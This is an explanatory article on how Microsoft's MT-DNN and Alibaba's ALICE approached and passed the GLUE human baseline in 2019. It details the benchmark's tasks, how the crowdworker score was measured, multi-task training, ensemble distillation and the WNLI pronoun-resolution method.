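# The first systems to pass the human score on the GLUE language benchmark: Microsoft's MT-DNN and Alibaba's ALICE in 2019

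## What GLUE tested and how the human score of 87.1 was measured

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark that tests computer systems on nine English-language tasks and gives each system a single overall score out of 100. On 6 June 2019, Microsoft's MT-DNN (Multi-Task Deep Neural Network) reached 87.6 (Microsoft, 2019), becoming the first system to pass the human score of 87.1, which was set by a group of crowdworkers. The nearest rival, ALICE from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 86.3.

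Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE because most language models of the time handled only one task each and did badly on text unlike their training data. They used existing datasets that researchers already considered hard. Any system can enter if it accepts one or two sentences and returns a label or a number. The entrant runs the system on the test questions and uploads its answers to GLUE's website, which scores them against hidden labels and lists the system on a public leaderboard. Each user can submit only twice a day, to stop people from fitting their systems to the hidden labels by trial and error. Wang and colleagues' own best model scored 70.0.

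### BERT, fine-tuning and ensembles

MT-DNN and ALICE both grew out of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in October 2018. BERT learns in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs only raw text, in this case 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They usually replaced the chosen piece with a blank. To keep the model from depending on blanks, which never occur in later use, they substituted a random word in a tenth of cases and left the original in another tenth. The model also had to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Training on these predictions gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The large version of BERT has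 340 million of them.

Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task with labelled examples. BERT converts its input into a list of vectors, one for each word piece and one at the front, C, that represents the whole input. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, a table of weights W with one row for each possible answer. The layer multiplies C by each row, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to one, written softmax(CWᵀ). Training on the task's examples adjusts W and all of BERT's own parameters together, which takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained model separately for each task. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT.

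An ensemble is a set of trained models whose predictions are combined by averaging or voting. Models that differ only in the randomness of their training make partly different mistakes, so combining them cancels some of the mistakes out. On SQuAD, a question-answering test outside GLUE, Devlin and colleagues combined seven BERT models and raised the score on held-back practice questions from 90.9 to 91.8.

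### The nine tasks and the scoring rule

Nangia and Bowman (2019) collected the human results in the table below and compared them with BERT's in *Human vs. Muppet*. Several tasks involve judging whether one sentence entails another, meaning that a reader who accepts the first would have to accept the second.

| Task | Question | Training examples | Metric | Human | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
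| CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy / F1 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 89.3 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson / Spearman correlation | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.6 / 86.5 |
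| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | accuracy / F1 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy on familiar / unfamiliar kinds of text | 92.0 / 92.8 | 86.7 / 85.9 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence from Wikipedia answer the question? | 108,000 | accuracy | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | accuracy | 93.6 | 70.1 |
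| WNLI | Does the sentence entail a version with its pronoun filled in? | 634 | accuracy | 95.9 | 65.1 |

The QNLI figures are for the task's original version, which GLUE's creators later replaced with a slightly smaller one that removed a shortcut. Accuracy is the percentage of right answers. F1 combines the percentage of pairs marked as paraphrases that really are paraphrases with the percentage of real paraphrases that the system finds. The Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformed guessing and 100 for perfect answers (GLUE multiplies all correlations by 100), so the human score of 66.4 on CoLA does not mean that people got a third of the sentences wrong.

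The GLUE score is the plain average over the nine tasks. Where a task has two metrics, GLUE averages these first, which gives the crowdworkers 83.55 on MRPC, 92.65 on STS-B, 69.95 on QQP and 92.4 on MNLI. Their GLUE score is then

(66.4 + 97.8 + 83.55 + 92.65 + 69.95 + 92.4 + 91.2 + 93.6 + 95.9) / 9 = 783.45 / 9 = 87.05,

which Nangia and Bowman published as 87.1. The rule takes no account of the size of a task. WNLI, with 146 test questions, weighs as much as QQP with 391,000.

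### WNLI and the score of 65.1

WNLI descends from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Experts wrote the sentences so that simple word statistics would not reveal the answer. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues turned each sentence into several sentence pairs by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* (Bowman, 2019) gives the example "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry". The correct label is "entailment" when this sentence is paired with "Joan was hungry", but not when it is paired with "Jane was hungry".

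The answer is "not entailment" for 95 of the 146 pairs in the test set, so a program that always gives this answer scores 65.1. None of the models that Wang and colleagues trained did better, and they submitted the constant answer in place of their models' answers. Devlin and colleagues did the same for BERT. The task was difficult partly because the training set was tiny. It was also difficult because some second sentences in the development set, the labelled questions on which researchers check their progress, happen to occur in the training set with the opposite answer. A model that memorises its training examples therefore gets those questions wrong. One early model answered only 9.9% of the development questions correctly.

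The crowdworkers answered 139 of 145 WNLI questions correctly, or 95.9%. This is good evidence that the task was not broken, although Devlin and colleagues called it "problematic" and several other teams explained their results by supposing that it was broken. WNLI accounts for 3.4 points of the crowdworkers' 6.6-point lead over BERT on GLUE.

### Nangia and Bowman's study

GLUE had no human score when it opened. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* says the score was added in February 2019, some months after BERT had made people wonder how much room machines still had to improve. To measure it, Nikita Nangia and GLUE co-creator Samuel Bowman, both at New York University, hired crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) through a platform named Hybrid.

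In the training phase for each task, workers read short instructions and labelled 20 random examples from the task's development set, five to a page. A button at the bottom of each page revealed the correct answers. Workers who scored below 65% could not continue. This threshold was deliberately low, and the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones, so the training phase screened out little more than careless workers. Training paid $7.60 an hour on average, and the main work paid $17.

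For the main work, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random questions from each task's test set, except for WNLI. They counted 147 questions in that test set, one more than Wang and colleagues, and used 145 because they lost two to a data preparation error. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. About 2% of the MNLI questions ended in a tie, which Nangia and Bowman resolved by choosing the tied label that was more common in the development set. For STS-B, they averaged the five similarity ratings.

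### Why they call the result conservative

Nangia and Bowman believe that people could do better than 87.1. Part of their evidence comes from CoLA, whose creators had earlier tested five linguistics doctoral students on 200 sentences. The students' majority vote scored 71.3, against the crowd's 66.4. Using 71.3 for CoLA would raise the human GLUE score to 87.6, the score MT-DNN reached in June. This estimate is rough because the two groups worked on separate samples, but it gives an idea of how much the human score depended on who was tested.

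The other weak spot is QQP, where BERT scored more than 12 points of F1 above the crowd workers. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material behind the labels and could not find short instructions that matched them. For example, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" are labeled as the same question, but a question about free university education for Indians in Europe and one about free education for Indian students in any country are not. BERT had 364,000 examples from which to learn the distinction, while each worker had 20.

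To see how far unclear instructions had lowered the human score, Nangia and Bowman looked only at questions on which all five workers agreed. This removes questions that the instructions left open, but also questions that are simply hard. They used BERT as a check, reasoning that only the hard ones should lower the score of a model with so much training data. Humans scored 93.7 on the remaining questions and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. On MRPC the workers went from well behind BERT to slightly ahead, while on QQP they still trailed. However, 93.7 can't replace 87.1 as the human score, because five people seldom agree on a wrong answer, so picking questions by human agreement favours humans.

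A further experiment cut BERT's training data to bring its conditions closer to the workers'. Fine-tuned on at most 5,000 examples per task, it scored 75.8; with limits of 1,000 and 500, it scored 70.7 and 68.5. Its accuracy on MNLI text from the same genres as the training data fell from 86.7 to 61.8, and with 1,000 examples or fewer it dropped below the workers on MRPC and QQP as well. Its QNLI score held up much better, perhaps because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pre-training data. Even 500 examples are 25 times what a worker received, though the workers had a lifetime of experience with English and BERT had its pre-training.

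### Later criticism of human baselines

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argued that such comparisons between people and machines tend to favour machines. They wrote mainly about SQuAD and GLUE's successor SuperGLUE, which reused Nangia and Bowman's human score of 93.6 for RTE. Their most basic objection is that people and systems answer different sets of questions. On RTE, systems answer all 3,000 questions, while the workers answered 500. A random sample of that size is fair, but it leaves an uncertainty of about two points either way on RTE, and Nangia and Bowman published no margin of error for any task.

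Tedeschi and colleagues also object to low pay, but that barely applies here, since the GLUE annotators earned $17 an hour, compared with $3.60 for one of SuperGLUE's human scores. Their demand for details about the annotators does apply, because *Human vs. Muppet* gives neither the number of workers nor their backgrounds. Their point about faulty labels applies too. A system can learn a dataset's quirks from its training examples and match even a doubtful label, while a person who reads the sentence sensibly is marked wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues do not conclude that humans are still ahead, because they write that this claim would also need better experiments.

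The majority answer of five workers is a kind of ensemble, and probably scores higher than one typical worker would. For SWAG, a test of choosing the most likely next sentence, Devlin and colleagues quote human scores of 85.0 for a single expert and 88.0 for five annotations combined, though on only 100 questions.

More recent work supports the concern about which people are used to set the human score. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Native English speakers from a crowdsourcing platform got 69.0% right, crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5%, and local students with English as a second language got 80.8%. A system that scored 75% would be above or below "human performance" depending on which group the researchers had hired. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding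 models, which turn texts into vectors so that their meanings can be compared, and found that the models often beat humans on datasets where the human annotators disagreed with each other. A "superhuman" score on those datasets may reflect a fit to quirks in the labels, much as on QQP.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions and examples. Researchers would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the share of those adults that a system outperforms, with its uncertainty, instead of a single human score. The measurement behind 87.1 fails nearly all of these requirements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities,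 is less demanding. It requires researchers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any important difference between the human and machine tests. Nangia and Bowman report most of this, but not the number or background of the workers.

The crowdworker figure has the advantage of consistency, because Nangia and Bowman used the same procedure for all nine tasks. Earlier human figures came from unrelated studies: a vote of five experts for CoLA, the average accuracy of crowdworkers for the original Winograd questions (92.1%), and rates of agreement between annotators for RTE, which ran from 80% to 97% depending on the year of the data. An average of these would mean very little. Nangia and Bowman took their questions from the test sets because the development sets differ in kind for some tasks. The leaderboard cannot score a partial set of answers,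 so they sent the workers' answers privately to GLUE's organisers, who checked them against the same hidden labels used to score machines. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), GLUE's creators describe the level that the machines had passed as that of "non-expert humans".

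## MT-DNN from January to April 2019: training on many tasks and learning from ensembles

Four Microsoft researchers, Xiaodong Liu, Pengcheng He, Weizhu Chen and Jianfeng Gao, developed MT-DNN. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, described the first version in January. Google's researchers had fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each GLUE task, so the copy that learned RTE from 2,500 examples got nothing from the 393,000 examples of MNLI, a very similar task. Liu and colleagues trained one model on all the tasks together. It scored 82.2 on GLUE, compared with 80.4 for BERT. (BERT's score became 80.5 when GLUE's creators replaced the QNLI data at the end of January.)

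### A shared encoder with an output layer for each task

Most of MT-DNN is an encoder that all the tasks share, a copy of the large version of BERT. Each task also has its own small output layer.

For CoLA and SST-2, which have single-sentence inputs, MT-DNN uses the same output layer as BERT. For STS-B, the layer multiplies C, BERT's vector for the whole input, by a single row of weights to predict the similarity as one number. For QNLI, the layer scores how well a sentence answers a question.

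The other tasks compare two texts, and they use a more elaborate layer from an earlier model called SAN (stochastic answer network). This layer uses the vectors of all the words instead of C alone. Its initial state is a weighted average of the word vectors in the second text. At each of five steps, it weights the words of the first text based on its current state, updates the state with their weighted average, and computes a probability for each possible answer. It then averages these probabilities over the steps to make the final prediction. Without any multi-task learning, the SAN layer raised BERT's accuracy on the development sets only slightly, from 86.3 to 86.6 on MNLI and from 71.1 to 72.0 on RTE.

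### The training loop

Training starts with BERT's published parameters in the encoder and random ones in the output layers. It then goes as follows:

1. Divide each task's training examples into batches of 32, so that every batch belongs to a single task.
2. Put the batches of all tasks together and shuffle them.
3. Take the next batch, run it through the encoder and its task's output layer, and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.
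4. Work out how each parameter affects the loss, and change the parameters of the encoder and of that task's output layer slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Go through all the batches this way, then reshuffle and start again, for at most five passes.

For most tasks, the loss on an example is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.30 when P is 0.1. For STS-B, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true similarity.

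Every batch changes the encoder, so tasks with more examples influence it most. MNLI and QQP supply about four fifths of GLUE's training examples, and RTE about 0.25%. This hurt performance on CoLA, which has few examples and is the only GLUE task that tests grammar. In a revised version of the paper, with results from 25 February, Liu and colleagues reported that the jointly trained model scored 58.9 on CoLA, below BERT's 60.5. They therefore added a final stage, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each task's examples. This raised the CoLA score to 62.5 and the overall GLUE score from 81.7 to 82.7.

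### Why small tasks gained most

In January, MT-DNN raised the test score on RTE from BERT's 70.1 to 75.5, while the MNLI score hardly changed. The difference was smaller between the two paraphrase tasks, where MRPC, which has far fewer examples than QQP, gained about a point and QQP gained 0.3. A model can easily memorise RTE's few examples without learning what entailment is. MNLI's examples are labelled for nearly the same distinction, and joint training lets the model use what its encoder learns from them on RTE. By February, the RTE score had reached 81.4, including 2.3 points from the final fine-tuning.

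An experiment from New York University supports this explanation. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) trained BERT on one larger task before fine-tuning it on the target task. BERT alone scored 70.0 on RTE's development set. Training on MNLI first raised the score to 83.4, and training on QQP first raised it to 74.7, but training BERT first to spot sentences with swapped words lowered it to 59.6. So the gain depends on how closely the extra task resembles RTE, and extra labelled data can do harm. On the test set, training on MNLI first gave 80.1, so one well-chosen task brought most of the improvement that MT-DNN got from training on all the tasks.

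The benefit was also uneven in later results from Microsoft. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with and without multi-task learning on five GLUE tasks. Multi-task learning raised the RTE score from 63.5 to 79.1, while the other four tasks gained less than a point each.

### Adapting to new tasks with few examples

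Liu and colleagues also tested MT-DNN on two datasets outside GLUE. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, but the first sentence in each pair is a photo caption. In SciTail, the task is to decide whether a sentence from the web entails a statement based on a science question. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller "base" versions of MT-DNN and BERT on random fractions of the training data and measured accuracy on the development sets.

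| Share of training data | SNLI examples | BERT | MT-DNN | SciTail examples | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 549 | 52.5 | 82.1 | 23 | 51.2 | 81.9 |
| 1% | 5,493 | 78.1 | 85.2 | 235 | 82.2 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 54,936 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 2,359 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| 100% | 549,367 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 23,596 | 94.3 | 95.7 |

With 23 training examples from SciTail, a task with two possible answers, BERT did barely better than chance, while MT-DNN was right more than 80% of the time. With the full training data, the difference almost disappeared.

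Microsoft Research concluded in a March 2019 blog post, *Towards universal language embeddings*, that MT-DNN's vectors were "substantially more universal" than BERT's. The experiment does not support so broad a claim. SNLI and SciTail are both entailment tasks, and MT-DNN had already been trained on MNLI, another entailment task, so it needed the 23 or 549 examples only to adjust to a new kind of text. A fairer test of universality would have used a type of task that GLUE does not include.

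### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of MT-DNNs is more accurate than a single one, but it takes more computation to run because every model in it has to process every input. In *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (April 2019), Liu, He and colleagues tried to match an ensemble's accuracy with a single model. They used knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another model or an ensemble (the teacher).

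The researchers first trained six MT-DNNs on all the tasks. To make them differ, they started from versions of BERT that either kept or ignored capital letters, and varied the dropout rate, the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step. They kept the three models that did best on the development sets of MNLI and RTE, then fine-tuned each one separately on MNLI, QQP, RTE and QNLI. The three resulting models for each task formed an ensemble that served as the teacher for that task. They left the other five tasks without teachers to see whether distillation helped there too.

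Each teacher then processed its task's training examples. For an example X and a possible answer c, the three models give probabilities Q¹, Q² and Q³, and their average is the soft target:

Q(c|X) = (Q¹(c|X) + Q²(c|X) + Q³(c|X)) / 3.

Soft targets contain information that the correct label leaves out. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences that a model might have to classify by sentiment. "I really enjoyed the conversation with Tom" is clearly positive, while "Tom and I had an interesting conversation" could be either positive or negative. Labeling both "positive" hides this difference, but a teacher model would give "positive" a probability close to 1 for the first sentence and split the probability more evenly for the second.

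The student is a new MT-DNN, which goes through the same training loop as before with a different loss for the four tasks that have teachers. If P(c|X) is the student's probability for answer c, there are two terms:

hard loss = −log P(correct answer|X)

soft loss = −Σ Q(c|X) log P(c|X), summed over all possible answers c.

The loss for the example is the average of the soft and hard losses. Liu and colleagues based their method on a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google. Hinton's group had recommended giving the hard loss much less weight, but Liu and colleagues found that the weighting made no significant difference.

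As an invented example, suppose the correct answer to an RTE question is "entailment", and the three models in the teacher give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Averaging these gives a soft target of 0.7 for "entailment" and 0.3 for "not entailment". If the student gives "entailment" 0.8, the hard loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22, the soft loss is −(0.7 × log 0.8 + 0.3 × log 0.2) = 0.64, and their average is 0.43. If the student gives 0.99, the hard loss falls to 0.01, but the soft loss rises to 1.39 and the average to 0.70. The average is lowest at 0.85, halfway between the label's 1 and the teacher's 0.7. Training therefore pushes the student towards the right answer, but with less confidence when the teacher's probability for that answer is lower.

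After this joint training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the student on each task as usual. The student is as large as an ordinary MT-DNN, but it needs less computation than the ensemble because one model runs instead of three. The system that passed the human score in June was a different one. *RoBERTa* (2019), a Facebook paper on a better way to train BERT, lists that MT-DNN entry, which scored 87.6, among the ensembles, whereas the student is a single model.

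### What distillation added

The distilled model scored 83.7 on GLUE, ahead of ALICE's 83.3. The table shows each version's test results. For tasks with two metrics, it shows their average.

| Task | BERT | MT-DNN, January | MT-DNN, February | Distilled MT-DNN, April | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | 87.35 | 88.35 | 89.65 | 89.65 | 83.55 |
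| STS-B | 87.05 | 88.0 | 89.15 | 89.3 | 92.65 |
| QQP | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.15 | 81.15 | 69.95 |
| MNLI | 86.3 | 86.35 | 86.35 | 87.1 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 98.0 (old version) | 93.1 | 96.0 | 91.2 (old version) |
| RTE | 70.1 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| Published GLUE score | 80.5 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 87.1 |

Liu and colleagues' February model had already made much of the improvement that they later credited entirely to distillation. They compared the distilled model with the January one, which it beat by 1.5 points on GLUE overall and 9.6 on RTE. It also scored higher on CoLA, MRPC and STS-B, which had no teachers. Compared with the February model, the distilled model gained 1.0 point overall and 3.7 on RTE, and nothing on SST-2, MRPC or QQP. Among the tasks without a teacher, only CoLA still improved substantially on the test set.

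The researchers also compared the student with the ensembles on the development sets. For the four tasks without a teacher, they built ensembles in the same way but did not use them in training.

| Task | Teacher used? | MT-DNN | Student | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | yes | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| QQP | yes | 90.55 | 90.65 | 91.3 |
| RTE | yes | 83.4 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| QNLI | yes | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
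| MRPC | no | 89.25 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| CoLA | no | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| SST-2 | no | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| STS-B | no | 90.65 | 90.9 | 91.85 |

Liu and colleagues write that the student keeps nearly all of the ensembles' improvement. On average over these eight tasks it does, gaining 1.25 points over the ordinary MT-DNN compared with the ensembles' 1.4. But the average depends heavily on RTE and MRPC, which have only 276 and 408 development questions. On RTE, the student answered about five more questions correctly than its teacher. On MNLI, QQP and QNLI, which have much larger development sets, the student kept at most half of the ensemble's gain.

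### QNLI as a ranking problem

GLUE presents QNLI as a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. Its creators had made it from SQuAD, however, so the same question occurs with several candidate sentences. From the beginning, Liu and colleagues had MT-DNN compare these candidates. The output layer gives each candidate A for a question Q a relevance score, Rel(Q, A), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

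P(A⁺|Q) = exp(Rel(Q, A⁺)) / Σ exp(Rel(Q, A)),

where A⁺ is the correct candidate and the sum runs over all candidates for Q. Training raises the probability of A⁺. At test time, as *FreeLB* (2019) describes for a later system that copied the method, the program finds the candidates that belong to the same question and labels the one with the higher score "entailment" and the other "not entailment".

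Ranking is easier than classification because the model only has to identify the better of two sentences, not whether each is good enough. On the original QNLI development set, ranking alone raised BERT's accuracy from 90.5 to 96.1, and multi-task learning added another 1.3 points. Ranking also explains much of MT-DNN's 1.8-point lead over BERT in January, of which QNLI contributed about 0.8 points and RTE 0.6. The January paper nevertheless attributed the gain solely to multi-task learning; the February revision changed this to "mainly". According to *RoBERTa*, the ranking approach "significantly simplifies the task" and makes results impossible to compare directly with BERT's.

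Liu and colleagues at first treated the new version of QNLI as ordinary classification, and MT-DNN scored 93.1, only 0.4 above BERT. For the April model, they trained a ranking model on the old data and a classifier on the new data, then merged their answers, which raised the score to 96.0. The distilled model's classifier had scored 93.2 on the development set, so most of the improvement since February probably came from the ranking.

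The crowdworkers judged each pair on its own, and they used the original test set because Nangia and Bowman had collected their answers before the new one appeared. BERT scored 92.7 on the new test set and 91.1 on the old one. Nangia and Bowman therefore consider 91.2 a very conservative estimate of what people would score on the new version. (Their results table lists the 92.7 under the old version, but their footnote and Microsoft's tables show that it belongs to the new one.)

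### The average without WNLI

In April, MT-DNN was 3.4 points below the human score, and WNLI alone accounts for a gap of that size. Without WNLI, the distilled model's average over the remaining eight tasks is

(65.4 + 95.6 + 89.65 + 89.3 + 81.15 + 87.1 + 96.0 + 85.1) / 8 = 689.3 / 8 = 86.16,

while the crowdworkers' is 687.55 / 8 = 85.94. By this measure MT-DNN was already slightly ahead of them two months before it passed the human score.

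The nine columns have an average of 83.82, but the total in the paper and on the leaderboard is 83.7. If the total is right and one of the eight columns other than WNLI is slightly wrong, the average without WNLI is between 85.97 and 86.08, still just above the crowdworkers' average. The MT-DNN entry that Nangia and Bowman recorded on 24 May has no such discrepancy. Its average is 83.9 across all nine tasks and 86.2 without WNLI.

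This lead came from three tasks, with MT-DNN 11.2 points ahead on QQP, 6.1 on MRPC and 4.8 on QNLI. It was behind on the other five, by as much as 8.5 points on RTE. If QNLI is also excluded, the crowdworkers lead by 85.2 to 84.8. If their QNLI score had risen by the same 1.6 points as BERT's with the new test set, their average over the eight tasks would have been 86.14, almost equal to MT-DNN's 86.16.

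## The score of 87.6 on 6 June 2019 and the pronoun task that decided it

On 6 June 2019 a new MT-DNN ensemble stood at the top of the leaderboard with 87.6, half a point above the crowdworkers and 1.3 points above ALICE. Microsoft attributed the improvement mainly to WNLI, the pronoun task, where a new method had raised MT-DNN's score from 65.1, the score of the constant answer "not entailment", to 89.0. Microsoft described the method only briefly, as a model that computes the semantic similarity between a pronoun and the nouns it might refer to, and mentioned "other improvements" without naming them. A news report, Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score*, remarked on the lack of detail. (It gives the human score as 85.1, a misprint for 87.1.)

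The four MT-DNN researchers published the method in July in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It combines semantic similarity with a technique that another team had published in May.

### Kocijan's method: filling in the blank

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the only competition, in 2016, began with 60 pronoun questions from published texts, which were easier to collect. The best of the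 six programs answered 58% correctly.

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, were the first to beat the constant answer on WNLI. They used BERT's ability to predict missing words, which it had learned in pre-training, whereas earlier teams had fine-tuned it with a new output layer. Their program matches the two sentences of a WNLI pair to find the pronoun and the noun that replaces it. It then blanks out the pronoun and has BERT compute how probable each noun in the sentence is as a filler. If the noun from the second sentence is the most probable, the answer is "entailment".

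BERT answered 65.8% of the test questions correctly this way without any further training, one question more than the constant answer. Fine-tuning it on WSCR, a collection of similar but easier pronoun questions from 2012, raised this to 71.9%. For each WSCR sentence, with one right and one wrong noun, the loss was

−log P(right) + 20 × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + 0.2).

The first term rewards a high probability for the right noun. The second adds a penalty unless the right noun is at least 22% more probable than the wrong one, since e⁰·² ≈ 1.22.

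The best model scored 74.7% and had an extra stage of training before WSCR. The researchers searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain the same noun twice and blanked out the second one, which gave them 2.4 million practice questions without human labelling. When they checked 200 of these, they found 8.5% impossible to answer from the sentence alone.

### The hybrid model

He and colleagues kept the blank-filling method and the WSCR data, left out the Wikipedia stage, and added a second way of scoring each noun. The model handles a WNLI question as follows:

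1. Find the pronoun in the first sentence and match the words around it with the second sentence. The words left over are the candidate noun. One WNLI sentence describes a cookstove warming a kitchen and continues "the lamplight made it seem even warmer". It occurs in three pairs, which propose the cookstove, the kitchen and the lamplight. The program merges them into one question with three options.
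2. Replace the pronoun in the sentence S with as many blanks as the candidate A has word pieces, and compute the probability of each piece aₖ. The masked-language-model score is their geometric mean, so that long candidates don't lose merely for being long: P_mask(A|S) = exp((1/n) Σ log P(aₖ|S)), where n is the number of pieces.
3. Run the original sentence and the candidate through the encoder together. Combine the vectors hₖ of the candidate's pieces into one vector v = Σ αₖhₖ, with weights αₖ = softmax(CᵀW₁hₖ/√d). Here C is BERT's vector for the whole input, d is the length of the vectors and W₁ is a table of learned weights.
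4. Compare v with the pronoun's vector p through a second table of learned weights, W₂. This gives the similarity Sim = pᵀW₂v, which the model turns into a probability: P_sim = 1/(1 + exp(−Sim)).
5. Average the two scores, Score(A, S) = (P_mask + P_sim)/2, and choose the candidate with the highest result. Its pair gets the answer "entailment", and the others get "not entailment".

Training adds three losses together. One raises P_mask for the right noun, and another pushes P_sim towards 1 for right nouns and 0 for wrong ones. The third, the ranking loss, acts on the difference Δ between the final scores of the right and the wrong noun:

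log(1 + exp(−γ(Δ + β))), with γ = 10 and β = 0.6.

The plus sign before β is probably a misprint. With a plus sign, the loss is only 0.002 when the two nouns tie, so training would hardly separate them. In Kocijan's loss, the right noun has to score higher than the other by a margin. Here that would require Δ − β, which would make the loss at a tie 6.0.

WSCR has 1,886 sentences, of which He and colleagues used 1,322 for training and 564 to choose between versions of the model. They didn't train on WNLI's own examples, and instead merged its training and development sets into one set of 705 questions for checking progress. This avoided the problem of repeated sentences with opposite answers. They started from Google's published BERT rather than an MT-DNN encoder already trained on the other GLUE tasks, so the WNLI answers in the June entry did not benefit from multi-task learning across GLUE,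 the idea that gave MT-DNN its name.

### What each part contributed

Pengcheng He and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time. The table below shows accuracy on the 705 WNLI questions used for checking, the 285 original Winograd sentences (WSC), and the 60 questions from the 2016 competition (PDP60).

| Version | WNLI | WSCR | WSC | PDP60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 85.6 | 75.1 | 90.0 |
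| Without similarity score | 74.5 | 82.4 | 72.6 | 86.7 |
| Without masked-language-model score | 75.1 | 83.7 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| Without ranking loss | 74.8 | 85.1 | 71.9 | 91.7 |

Each part added two to three points on WNLI. These are modest differences for 705 questions, but both scores helped on all four datasets, so chance is a less likely explanation. The ranking loss seems to hurt on PDP60, though the difference is a single question.

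Two examples suggest why the scores complement each other. In the first, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the speaker must "get it repaired". The masked-language-model score correctly favours the roof, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. That score is wrong on the sentence about demonstrators who advocated violence, where neither noun is much more common in that position, but the similarity score is correct. The roof sentence is weak evidence of understanding, however, because simple word statistics can solve it. In their 2022 history, Kocijan and colleagues cite it as one of 37 such sentences in the original collection, contrary to the rules of the challenge.

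On the test set, a single hybrid model answered 122 of 146 questions correctly, a score of 83.6. To raise the leaderboard score further, He and colleagues saved the model's answers after each pass through the training data and took a majority vote over the last six passes. This ensemble answered 130 questions correctly, or 89.0%.

He and colleagues report that their single model improved on Kocijan's best model by 11.7 points, based on a score of 71.9 for Kocijan's model. Kocijan's own paper gives that score as 74.7, so the improvement was 8.9 points, or 13 questions.

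### Whether the rewriting exploits the dataset

Recovering the pronoun and the noun depends on how GLUE's creators built WNLI, but it reveals nothing about the answer. It restores the original form of the questions, which GLUE's creators had turned into sentence pairs, and a person who reads a pair immediately sees which noun replaced the pronoun.

Choosing between candidates combines several test questions and assumes that exactly one of them has the answer "entailment". He and colleagues measured the benefit of this by also using the trained model as a classifier, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own using a fixed threshold. Accuracy on the checking questions fell from 77.1 to 74.6. The same difference on the test set would be three or four questions, about half of MT-DNN's lead over the crowdworkers.

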